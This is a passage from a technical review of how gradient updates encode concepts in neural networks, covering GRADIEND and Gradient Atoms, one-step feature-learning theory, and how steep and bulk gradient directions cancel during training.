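A direction learned from "she" and "he" might represent gender in general or only those two pronouns. Drechsel and Herbold tested their encoders on pairs not used in training, such as "woman" and "man". The encoders for the BERT family separated these pairs, though less cleanly than the pronouns. The encoder for RoBERTa, a closely related model, had apparently learned a feature specific to "she" and "he".

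In a later test, reported in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) built a sentiment direction from ten positive and ten negative adjectives, holding some of them out of training. The direction separated the training words clearly and the held-out words more weakly but still visibly. This is better evidence for a concept than the pronoun results, although there were few held-out words.

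Drechsel and Herbold also added the direction to BERT's weights. They asked the model to fill in names in stereotyped sentences, such as one about a friend who loves taking care of babies. Before the change, female names had a total probability of 41% and male names 54%. One setting changed these to 95% and 3%, and another to 3% and 94%. Accuracy on unrelated hidden words fell only from 49.6% to 49.0%. For race and religion, changing the weights usually had much less effect on measured bias. For two of the three pairs of races, it also lowered an average language-modelling score by more than five points.

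The gender result is strong evidence that one direction can control how BERT uses gender while leaving most other abilities intact. It doesn't fully pass the production test, because BERT already associated names with genders, and adding the direction changed its preferences without teaching it the distinction. Balancing the two probabilities doesn't remove the concept either. A proper removal test would block this direction throughout training and check whether the model still learned gender.

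German articles provide a stricter test of specificity. The word for "the" depends on both the gender of a noun and its case, which marks its role in the sentence:

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" is used with masculine nouns in the nominative and with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) used this overlap to separate grammatical rules from memorised words. If a direction encodes a rule, turning "der" into "die" in one combination of gender and case should not change it in grammatically unrelated combinations. If the direction encodes a link between the two words, "der" should change wherever it occurs.

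GRADIEND was trained on six language models with up to 3.2 billion weights, using 19,000 to 61,000 Wikipedia sentences for each combination. The training for each direction included all the untargeted combinations as examples that required no change.

Training with the original method was unstable because the models often assigned such high probability to the correct article that its gradient was close to zero. Drechsel and colleagues therefore used the gradient for a deliberately wrong article as the input. Such small gradients complicate any attempt to find a learned concept in individual steps, because once a model has learned a concept, ordinary examples of it produce almost no gradient, even though the concept is stored in the weights.

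The results did not fit a pure rule. In GermanBERT, one direction came from swapping "die" and "der" between the feminine accusative and genitive. Applying it towards "die" raised that word's probability by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive, the intended target. It also raised it by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, although GRADIEND's training included both as cases that should not change. The encoder for this direction correlated at 0.92 with the expected labels, so good classification did not guarantee an effect limited to the intended case.

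Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights with the largest entries in each direction. For directions that swapped the same two articles, the most similar pair in each group shared between 75% and 90% of these weights, averaged over the models. In a control group with no articles in common, the figure was 39%. So directions for the same articles had many of their largest entries at the same weights, even when the grammar differed.

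The evidence is mixed. Some effects followed gender or case, and the largest model, a version of Llama, showed less spillover. Most changes in probability were below one percentage point, because Drechsel and colleagues chose interventions that preserved at least 99% of general language performance. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. For the readability test, this means a direction's label, such as "feminine", can be accurate enough to classify gradients but still misdescribe what the direction does.

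### Directions found without labels

GRADIEND can only look for concepts that someone has already named. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) instead searches for directions that recur across a set of training documents. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with about 4 billion weights, on 5,000 instructions and responses. He used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here totaling 2.2 million weights.

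Rosser computed one gradient for each document, apparently at the weights the model had reached after fine-tuning. A few weight directions have high curvature, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along them, and these would have dominated the analysis without rescaling. Rosser kept 50 curvature directions for each of the 136 added matrices, which reduced each gradient to 6,800 numbers, and divided each number by the square root of the curvature along its direction.

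The next step was sparse dictionary learning, which approximates every gradient as a combination of a few directions from a shared list:

gradient of document i ≈ α_{i,1} d₁ + α_{i,2} d₂ + … + α_{i,500} d₅₀₀

Most of the coefficients α are zero. Each direction d is an "atom", and a typical atom had non-zero coefficients for about 100 documents. To measure an atom's coherence, Rosser averaged the cosine similarity between the original gradients of its 20 most strongly associated documents. The average exceeded 0.5 for 5 of the 500 atoms and 0.1 for 43. Rosser describes most atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

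The five most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual answers, grammar editing, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. They grouped documents by the kind of response required rather than by subject. Rosser named the atoms by reading their leading documents, and did not report the coherence of 20 randomly drawn documents for comparison. The lack of a baseline hardly matters for the top scores, which are between 0.61 and 0.73, but it makes scores near 0.1 hard to interpret.

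Rosser then converted five atoms back into changes to the LoRA weights, and both added and subtracted each change at five strengths. The table gives the share of 100 test responses that showed each behaviour, with the highest and lowest results across the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
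| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Coherence did not predict how strongly an atom steered behaviour. The atom for bulleted lists raised its behaviour by 61 percentage points, while the much more coherent atom for yes-or-no answers added only 12. The atom for numbered lists was as coherent as the one for bulleted lists but raised its behaviour by only one point, which Rosser attributes to a ceiling effect. Five atoms are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that closer agreement among gradients does not always mean more influence on behaviour.

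The scoring also limits what the figures can show. Rosser scored responses by matching simple text patterns (regular expressions). For example, a response counted as a bulleted list if at least two lines began with a bullet mark. A falling score could mean that the model had stopped using a behaviour or that its responses had deteriorated. The third behaviour in the table, which the paper calls "refusal", is asking the user for missing input, such as a text that the instruction refers to but doesn't include. At the setting that reduced these requests from 50% to 0%, the model replied "Okay." instead. At high strengths, the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent.

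Bulleted lists are still a convincing case of control, since damage to the model would be unlikely to raise their frequency to 94%. As with BERT and gender, the unchanged model could already produce the behaviour. Subtracting an atom is closer to the removal test, but it suppresses the behaviour in a finished model and doesn't show that fine-tuning needed that direction to teach it. The text patterns measure only the target behaviour, so they provide almost no evidence of specificity.

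An atom also depends on the whole collection of gradients. Rosser could match a single document's gradient to "arithmetic" only after deriving the list of 500 atoms from 5,000 gradients.

Methods that cluster gradients also depend on many examples. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, used clusters to separate different ways of reasoning in training data. Rosser cites an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.7% for this kind of separation. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to treat the clusters in a mathematics dataset separately, its results improved by up to 10% over standard training. This improvement is weaker evidence than the F1 score that the clusters are meaningful, because even a random division of the data sometimes helped in their experiments on number puzzles.

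In image generation, *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,000 gradients per concept and decomposed them into directions that changed the picture. These gradients were taken with respect to the numbers that represent the prompt, so no weights were updated. The paper tested the method on a small model that drew geometric shapes, where the attributes that could vary were known. For squares, the method recovered the correct directions with precision and recall of about 0.96. For circles, precision fell to 0.73, and the method estimated eight directions instead of six. Decomposing many gradients can evidently recover real factors of variation, but it can also add spurious ones.

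The stage of training at which researchers take gradients may matter as much as how many they take. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) grouped the LoRA gradients of individual examples into what they call latent skills. They found little correlation between how similar two examples' gradients are and how similar the examples are in meaning, which agrees with Rosser's finding that atoms follow the type of task. Before grouping them, they trained the LoRA matrices on a warm-up set to make the gradients meaningful. If a concept is a direction that recurs throughout training, an encoder learned at the final checkpoint should also classify gradients from much earlier checkpoints. The need for a warm-up suggests that the encoder may fail on gradients from the earliest steps.

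## What can a network learn from one step?

The earliest gradients may be hard to decode, but the first step is the easiest to analyse mathematically because the weights are still random, so a proof can average over them. Since 2022, several groups have used this to work out what a network can learn from its first update and how large the batch must be.

Most of these proofs use the same simplified setting. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The target y depends on only a few of these numbers, or a few weighted sums of them, known as hidden directions. For example, the input might contain 1,000 numbers while the target is x₁ + x₁x₂. A hidden direction is a crude stand-in for a concept, since many inputs share it and the network has to learn that it matters.

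The network has two layers:

output = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)

Each term is one neuron. Its weights w set the input direction it responds to, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and a is the neuron's weight in the output layer. Researchers usually take one step on only the first layer, then fit the output weights on new data. The step has found a hidden direction if it turns a noticeable share of the neurons' weights towards that direction. With 1,000 input dimensions, a random set of weights has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction.

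### Why the first gradient points somewhere useful

The usual setup pairs the neurons so that their outputs cancel at the start. The network then predicts zero for every input, and its error is −y. With half the squared error as the loss, the first update to a neuron is:

update to w₁ = η a₁ × average of y σ′(w₁·x) x

Here η is the learning rate, σ′ is the slope of σ, and the average runs over the batch. Because w₁ is random, w₁·x mixes all the inputs, and the slope has almost no relationship with any one of them. We can therefore replace it with its average value c:

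update to w₁ ≈ η a₁ c × average of y x

The last factor measures how strongly the target correlates with each input. If y = x₁ + x₁x₂, the expected value is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other input, so the gradient points towards x₁.

In a batch of B examples, the other averages are not exactly zero. Each is typically about √(2/B) in size, and together they reduce the update's cosine with the x₁ direction to about 1/√(1 + 2d/B). This is the earlier formula for gradient noise, with a noise scale of roughly 2d examples. With d = 1,000 inputs, the cosine is 0.22 for a batch of 100, 0.58 for 1,000 and 0.91 for 10,000.

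The first gradient step moves every neuron's input weights in approximately the same direction, scaled by that neuron's output weight. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that the first gradient is therefore approximately a rank-1 matrix. If the target contains x₁ + x₂, the network learns the sum of the two inputs from this step, but not each input separately.

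### Fainter directions need larger batches

The target x₁x₂ has no correlation with any single input, so the approximation above predicts no useful update. But the slope depends slightly on x₁, in proportion to the neuron's starting weight on x₁, which is typically around 1/√d. This pushes the neuron slightly towards x₂, and its starting weight on x₂ likewise pushes it slightly towards x₁. Since the neurons start with different weights, they move in different directions and can together cover both inputs.

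Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that one step can find all the hidden directions this way if each of them appears in the target's average second derivatives. The batch must contain on the order of d² examples. They first subtracted the linear part of the target from the labels, because it contributes about √d times more to the gradient than the quadratic part does. The gradient also has terms for products of three or more inputs, each about √d times smaller than the one before.

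We can estimate the batch size B needed by comparing the signal in the gradient with the noise. Suppose the target first depends on the hidden directions at degree ℓ, where x₁ has degree 1, x₁x₂ has degree 2 and so on. The signal then has a size of about d^(−(ℓ−1)/2), and the noise in the gradient has a size of about √(d/B). The two are equal when B = d^ℓ.

| Target | Degree | Size of the push | Batch needed | With 1,000 inputs |
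|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | d | 1 thousand |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 1/√d | d² | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 1/d | d³ | 1 billion |

These figures leave out constant factors. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that the thresholds are real limits. If the batch grows more slowly than d^ℓ, where ℓ is the leap index, the share of each neuron's weights that lies along the hidden directions shrinks to zero as d increases. With a batch of order d^ℓ and a suitably large learning rate, that share stays above zero, and the neurons together cover every direction that appears at degree ℓ.

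When ℓ is 1, a batch of order d examples is necessary and sufficient, but the step finds only one direction. Finding several in one step takes at least d² examples. Directions that appear only at higher degrees need still larger batches, and the stronger, lower-degree terms in the gradient must be suppressed. In simulations with two hidden directions, one step found both from about 262,000 examples when the target had degree 2 and the input dimension was 512. At degree 3, it took about 2.1 million examples with an input dimension of only 128.

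### Does finding a direction improve predictions?

What a network can learn from one step also depends on the step's size. Ba and colleagues showed that a small first step improves the features, but the network still can't beat the best linear model, even after its output layer is refitted. With a step about as large as the starting weights, it can beat that model for some targets.

They also found a learning-rate threshold below which the leading direction of the updated weight matrix has essentially no alignment with the target, even though the update itself is aligned with it. An observer who has only the finished weights may therefore miss a direction that could be read from the update.

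Damian and colleagues provide the best evidence that one step can produce something reusable. After the step, they kept the first layer fixed and retrained the output layer on a new target that used the same hidden directions. The number of new examples required did not depend on the input dimension, d. In their experiment, when the first step used at least d² examples, the network could start learning a degree-3 target from a handful of new examples. When the first step used only about d examples, the network needed around d³ new examples. One large update had captured the directions the two tasks shared, though the network still had to learn how to use them for each task.

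Learning a direction in one step helps the network fit only the parts of the target that involve that direction. In a comparison by Dandi and colleagues, a network learned the direction x₁ after one step with a batch of order d for both targets, x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃. Refitting the output layer then captured x₁x₂ in the first target, but the network did no better on x₂x₃ in the second than with random features.

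In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) extend the one-step theory to deeper networks by removing the nonlinear function. They study how similarly each layer represents pairs of inputs. One step adds a rank-1 pattern aligned with the target to every layer's table of similarities. The pattern's strength grows with the square of the learning rate and with L(L + 1)(2L + 1)/6, where L is the layer number. This factor is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth.

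They then used the new similarities for ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions to limit the effect of noise. The step's only effect was to multiply every prediction by the same number, which undid some of the shrinkage. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, this never beat a well-tuned regression without the step. It helped only when the inputs varied strongly along one direction, the target depended on that direction, and the signal was strong enough relative to the noise. So a first update can contain information about the target in every layer and still fail to improve predictions. Ba and colleagues found that a nonlinear network can gain more, even when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

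### Learning one term at a time

Some targets that a network can't learn in one step are easy to learn in several. Consider x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each variable is +1 or −1. Only x₁ correlates with the target on its own. The target rises with x₂ when x₁ is +1 and falls with x₂ when x₁ is −1, so the two effects cancel on average. Once the neurons respond to x₁, their slopes differ between these two cases, and the effects no longer cancel. The network can then learn to respond to x₂ in the second step, which lets it learn x₃ in the third.

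| Inputs considered | Staircase target | Correlates with | x₁x₂x₃ alone | Correlates with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ | none |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ | x₂ | x₂x₃ | none |
| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 2 + x₃ | x₃ | x₃ | x₃ |

The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no such path. A network would have to respond to two of the inputs before the third correlated with the target, and the early gradients don't favour those two over the rest. This product is a small parity function, a kind of target that networks are known to learn slowly.

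*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea for targets whose complex terms build on simpler ones. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gave a broader definition. A target has the property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one input that no earlier term contained. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because its last term introduces two inputs at once. The 2022 paper proves that wide two-layer networks can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has this property. Almost every target with the property can be learned this way, apart from some symmetric exceptions.

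The leap of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase above, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjectured that training time grows roughly as d² for leaps of 1 or 2, as d³ for a leap of 3, and so on. They proved a version of this for one class of targets.

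*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn* extends the staircase to Gaussian inputs and a few large steps. With a fresh batch of order d at every step, the first layer learns exactly those directions that are linearly related to the target given the directions already learned. For the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², the first step finds the sum x₁ + x₂. The second step can then find the difference x₁ − x₂, because x₁² − x₂² equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which is linear in the difference once the sum is known. Changing the minus sign in the target to a plus removes this linear relation, and no fixed number of such steps will find the difference.

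With 1,000 inputs, three batches of a few thousand examples could therefore teach the three-term staircase, while a single step would need at least a million examples to find more than one direction. The sum of the three updates covers three directions, which no single update from the starting weights could do at that batch size. The third update on its own moves the weights towards x₃, but the same batch would have moved them towards x₁ if it had come first. In this idealised setting, skipping one step would only delay learning by a step, because the next batch could take its place.

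### The same batch twice

These limits assume that every step uses new examples. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that repeating a batch can remove some of them. One of their targets was h³ − 3h, where h is the input's position along a single hidden direction. This target is uncorrelated with h, so the first step doesn't find the direction, and neither does a second step on fresh data of the same size. In simulations of networks with 5,000 inputs and a batch of 15,000 examples, a second step on the same batch found the direction.

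The explanation is that the first update adds a small multiple of every example to the neuron's weights, scaled by the example's label. When the same example comes up again, it overlaps strongly with its own copy:

new response to an example ≈ old response + constant × its label + noise

The neuron's slope now depends on the label, so the second gradient includes averages of y²x and y³x as well as yx. For this target, y³ is correlated with h even though y is not, which is enough to reveal the direction.

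Dandi and colleagues call this "hidden progress". After the first step, the weights have no meaningful alignment with the hidden direction, but the second step depends on what the first one did. The first update contains traces of individual examples, and the general pattern emerges only when the network processes those examples again. A training step can therefore be necessary for learning a concept even if a simple test would not detect the concept in that step's update.

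Repetition doesn't help with every target. If the target is the same for h and −h, any function of the label is also the same for both, so none of them correlates with h. Similarly, if the target is x₁x₂x₃, flipping the signs of x₁ and x₂ together leaves the label unchanged, so even the label's square or cube gives no information about the sign of x₁. No fixed number of steps is enough for these targets with batches of order d.

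Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, confirmed the advantage of reusing batches in wide networks, where the number of neurons N grows in proportion to the number of inputs and examples. If the two learning rates grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, the number of directions that can emerge after the second step is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down. For example, exponents of 0.3 and 0.45 give two directions, compared with at most one after the first step. The target still needed a linear part when the batches were fresh, but not when they were reused.

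Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. Dandi and colleagues argue that real datasets contain so many similar examples that even a single pass may behave like repetition. This is plausible for text, which contains many near-duplicates, but they prove their result only for exact repetition.

### How much of this applies to language models?

The proofs assume random starting weights, which only the first step of a training run has. Many of the positive results also need an update about as large as the starting weights, far larger than the steps in DeepSeek's run. The proofs also assume that the layers are trained separately, often with the output layer fitted to completion, so even a "one-step" result includes much more training after the step. A theorem on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data, also concerns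 a single step but relies on different assumptions.

Batch size is less of an obstacle. If d is 4,096, a plausible width for a language model's layers, d² is about 17 million and d³ is about 69 billion. DeepSeek's batch of 100.6 million tokens is above the first figure and far below the second. But these thresholds assume that every example is relevant. If only 1% of examples involve the concept, even a linear direction needs about 41 million examples, 10,000 times the 4,096 it would otherwise need. Neighbouring tokens are also far from independent, which raises the number further.

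Gaussian inputs are probably the least realistic assumption. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for this assumption and analyse training on natural text instead. Their model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, but without the usual feed-forward layers. Training starts from very small random weights, and every gradient is computed from the whole dataset. They derived how fast the weights in each part of the model grow early in training. The table shows the leading terms of their formulas.

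| Steps taken | Output weights (× η) | Value weights (× η²) | Attention weights (× η⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 870 |

After the first step, the output weights reflect which words tend to follow which. From the second step, the value weights, which determine what information passes from one word to another, start to reflect which words appear earlier in the same passage. The attention weights, which determine how strongly words influence one another, begin to grow only at the third step. These weights combine both kinds of statistics, including how interchangeable two words such as "car" and "truck" are.

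Learning from real text seems to follow a staircase, in which the model builds a more abstract relation between words from simpler ones. After one step, an outside observer could use the word-pair table to calculate which words are interchangeable, because such words tend to follow the same words. The model's attention weights don't use that relation until later. The theory covers only the start of training, although Im and colleagues found that the trained weights matched it closely for longer than the proof guarantees.

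Whether a transformer learns a task can also depend on the order in which its layers are trained. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) studied an artificial task called the occurrence language. It proved that a transformer could not learn this task from one step on the attention weights followed by full training of the output layer. The task became learnable when one step on the output layer was taken before the attention step.

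One step is therefore unlikely to teach a random network a concept that depends on simpler ones it hasn't learned, unless the batch is enormous. A trained model already has many of those simpler concepts, so one step might teach it more. Su and colleagues, for instance, got a model to answer questions using stored single-step gradients, but only after training the starting weights for that purpose. If a model already recognises digits and columns, one step on a batch of sums that involve carrying might teach it to carry. The same batch would probably teach an untrained network little more than which digits are common.

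## How much of a step is cancelled by the steps that follow?

The proofs about single steps cover only the first update or the first few. In a full training run, thousands more steps follow, and some reverse what earlier steps did. A later batch may conflict with an earlier one, which leads to forgetting. Steps can also cancel when every batch is the same, because a step can be too long in one direction and too short in another.

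### Two weights with different curvature

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and this loss:

loss = ½ [100 (x − 0.1)² + (y − 1)²]

The loss is lowest at x = 0.1 and y = 1. The numbers 100 and 1 are the curvatures, which measure how quickly each weight's gradient changes as that weight changes. Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 1 and each weight contributes half of it.

Every step multiplies a weight's distance from its target by 1 − (learning rate × curvature). With a learning rate of 0.019, this factor is −0.9 for x, so each step moves x past its target to a point nine tenths as far away on the other side. For y the factor is 0.981, so y moves slowly towards its target without passing it.

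| Step | Move of x | x after the step | Move of y | y after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.190 | 0.190 | +0.019 | 0.019 |
| 2 | −0.171 | 0.019 | +0.019 | 0.038 |
| 3 | +0.154 | 0.173 | +0.018 | 0.056 |
| 4 | −0.139 | 0.034 | +0.018 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.100 | +0.003 | 0.853 |

Over the whole run, the steep weight, x, travels a distance of 1.9 for a net move of 0.1, while y covers about 85% of its way in 100 steps without reversing direction. x accounts for 99% of the squared length of the first update, but the total change is almost entirely in y. The first update therefore has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the total change. The sum of the first two updates has a similarity of 0.93, because the two moves of x nearly cancel.

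As in the grocery model, skipping the first step does little harm, but subtracting its update from the finished model does a lot. The subtraction moves x to −0.09 and raises the loss to 1.8, which is worse than before training. The damage comes from the steep weight, where a small change raises the loss a lot, so it is a poor measure of what the first step contributed.

A learning rate of 0.01 would take x straight to its target, but y would then cover only 63% of the distance to its own target in 100 steps. A higher learning rate would speed up progress in the flat direction but cause oscillation in the steep one. Above a learning rate of 0.02, the oscillation would grow at every step and training would fail.

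### Do real gradients point in steep directions?

In a large network, a steep direction is usually a combination of many weights. The steepest directions are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, a matrix that records the curvature in all directions. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained several networks to sort images into ten classes and measured how much of the true gradient lay along these directions. After a short initial period, the ten steepest contained nearly all of the gradient's squared length.

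As a group, these ten directions also changed slowly after about the first hundred steps, while the next ten changed quickly. For a small step, the loss falls by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. Following only the steep part of the gradient should therefore reduce the loss almost as much as following all of it. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning might happen almost entirely in very few directions. If so, anyone looking for a concept in an update would need to search only about ten directions.

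The same paper also reports a score for how closely the gradient aligns with its product with the Hessian. The score is high when the gradient lies in high-curvature directions. It was 0.96 for a standard network trained on handwritten digits and still 0.86 when the labels were random. Gradients can therefore concentrate in high-curvature directions even when the labels contain nothing general to learn.

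### Removing the steep part of every step

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the inference in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by changing the updates. They trained three small networks with SGD on batches of 50 examples.

| Network | Training data | Steep directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 handwritten digits | 10 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 small photographs | 10 |
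| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 sentences from film reviews | 2 |

Song and colleagues waited until the steep directions contained 95% of the true gradient's length, or about 90% of its squared length. From there, one copy of the run kept only the steep part of each update, and another kept only the rest, known as the bulk. They recalculated the steep directions at every step.

With steep-only updates, the training loss stopped falling and in the long run slowly rose. With bulk-only updates, it fell as fast as in ordinary training, even though most of each update had been removed. Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn. The steep-only weights stayed close to where they had been at the switch, while the bulk-only weights moved away about as fast as in ordinary training.

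To explain this, Song and colleagues describe the loss as a valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downwards. Minibatch noise keeps pushing the weights slightly up the walls, where the gradient points mainly back to the floor. But training makes progress by moving along the floor.

They illustrate this with two weights, x and y, and two training examples whose average loss is ½(1000x² + y²). The loss on one example is this average plus 100xy, and the loss on the other is the average minus 100xy. At x = 0 and y = 0.5, the true gradient, which is the gradient of the average loss, points entirely along y. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step on one example moves x by 0.005, and a step on the other moves it equally far in the opposite direction. After either step, the true gradient has a magnitude of about 5 along x and 0.5 along y, so the small change in x has turned it almost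 completely towards the steep x direction.

When Song and colleagues switched the digit network from minibatches to the full dataset, the gradient's alignment with steep directions disappeared almost at once. It returned just as quickly when they switched the other way. Yet the two kinds of training followed nearly the same path through weight space. Individual steps can therefore look completely different and still add up to almost the same total change.

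This limits what we can infer from the gradient noise scale. Even when a minibatch gradient closely matches the true gradient, the true gradient at those weights may mostly correct displacements that earlier batches caused, and later steps may reverse the movement.

### How far does the result extend?

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for losses with constant curvature that differs enough between directions, there is a range of learning rates at which a steep-only step raises the expected loss and a bulk-only step lowers it. Near the valley floor, a steep-only step has little error left to correct, so its noise raises the loss more than its correction lowers it. The proof assumes that a fixed share of all directions are steep, whereas Song and colleagues used two or ten steep directions in networks with thousands of weights.

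The steep part of an update can still be useful, however. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used bulk-only updates from the first step, and the loss often diverged early at larger learning rates. In the two-weight example, bulk-only training would leave x at 0 and never remove x's half of the loss. Song and colleagues switched to bulk-only updates only after the gradient had aligned with the steep directions, so their result doesn't rule out that a network learns something important in those directions before then.

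Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, rescaled the steep and bulk parts of each update separately instead of deleting either. They trained a transformer with 2 million weights for 4,000 steps, then multiplied one part of each update by factors from 0.1 to 3. Rescaling the steep part hardly affected training speed, but larger factors caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part sped up training considerably, while tripling both parts made it diverge. On two image classifiers, halving the steep part and quadrupling the bulk part matched the test accuracy of a 200-epoch run in 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

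For language models with 72 and 134 million weights, Zhou and colleagues estimated the steep directions from where recent updates varied most. Their method was about twice as fast as AdamW. This is the best evidence here that the division matters for language models, although these models are very small by current standards and the steep directions were only estimated. *DOME* (2025) likewise treats the steep directions as a "nuisance subspace" that training can suppress without much harm, but cautions that this interpretation depends on batch size.

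Averaging a few steps together doesn't remove the problem. In local SGD, several copies of a model train separately for a few steps and then average their weights. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) used four copies and five steps, so each averaged move combined 20 minibatch gradients. Training still stalled when only the steep part of the averaged move was kept, but it closely followed the ordinary run when only the bulk part was kept.

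The differences between the four copies also contained much of the information needed to find the steep directions. The copies started each round from the same weights, so these differences came from their different batches. According to the paper's theory, the copies differ most in steep directions mainly because minibatch noise is larger there, a relationship that Dimlioglu and colleagues take from earlier measurements.

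Optimizers with momentum cancel some of the oscillation before it reaches the weights, because the running average of successive gradients is small when they point in opposite directions. Song and colleagues measured this by comparing each update with the gradient, separately for the steep directions and the bulk. The resulting effective learning rates measure how strongly an optimizer follows each part of the gradient. The table gives their averages over the first 1,000 steps of training the transformer on its full dataset.

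| Optimizer | Steep directions | Bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Individual steps vary widely around these averages, but the share of the update in the steep directions is much smaller with Adam. In the digit network, these directions contained between 5% and 50% of the length of an Adam update, compared with nearly all of the gradient's length under plain SGD. Adam updates restricted to the steep directions still failed to reduce the loss. With Adam, then, less of each update is likely to be back-and-forth movement, and the raw gradient is a particularly poor guide to the lasting change a step will make.

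The meaning of "bulk" varies in this literature. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) uses it for directions that training leaves almost unchanged. Belrose and Scherlis calculated how small changes to a network's starting weights would change its final weights. In about 3,000 of 4,810 directions, the change in the final weights was almost identical to the change in the starting weights. Restricting training to these directions prevented learning unless the restriction was very loose, while training only in the remaining directions worked about as well as unrestricted training.

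The two findings can both be true because they concern different sets of directions. Song and colleagues define the bulk as all directions outside a few steep ones, so it probably includes both the directions where the network makes slow progress and many where almost nothing happens. A concept could occupy a small part of the bulk.

### Predicting the path without the oscillation

In the two-weight example, the oscillation dies out because the curvature is constant. In real networks, the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, the point at which oscillations start to grow. Training usually continues without diverging, and the curvature stays close to this limit. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

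Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain how the oscillation keeps the curvature in check. Suppose the steepness of the valley walls, S, varies along the floor:

loss from the walls = ½ S(y) x²

gradient for y = ½ S′(y) x²

Here x is the distance from the middle of the valley and S′ is the rate at which the walls get steeper along y. The gradient for y depends on x², so it is the same on both sides of the valley. As the weights bounce from one wall to the other, their moves along x cancel, but each bounce also pushes y slightly towards a part of the valley with gentler walls, and these pushes add up.

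Cohen and colleagues use this to predict the average path. They write the weights as a slowly moving average plus a displacement x along the steepest direction, and then average the gradient over many oscillations:

average gradient ≈ gradient at the average weights + ½ × (average of x²) × gradient of S

The average of x is zero, so the term that dominates most individual gradients disappears. The average of x² is unknown, but only one value keeps the curvature at its limit. Using that value gives a smooth path called the central flow. A more general version covers several steep directions at once.

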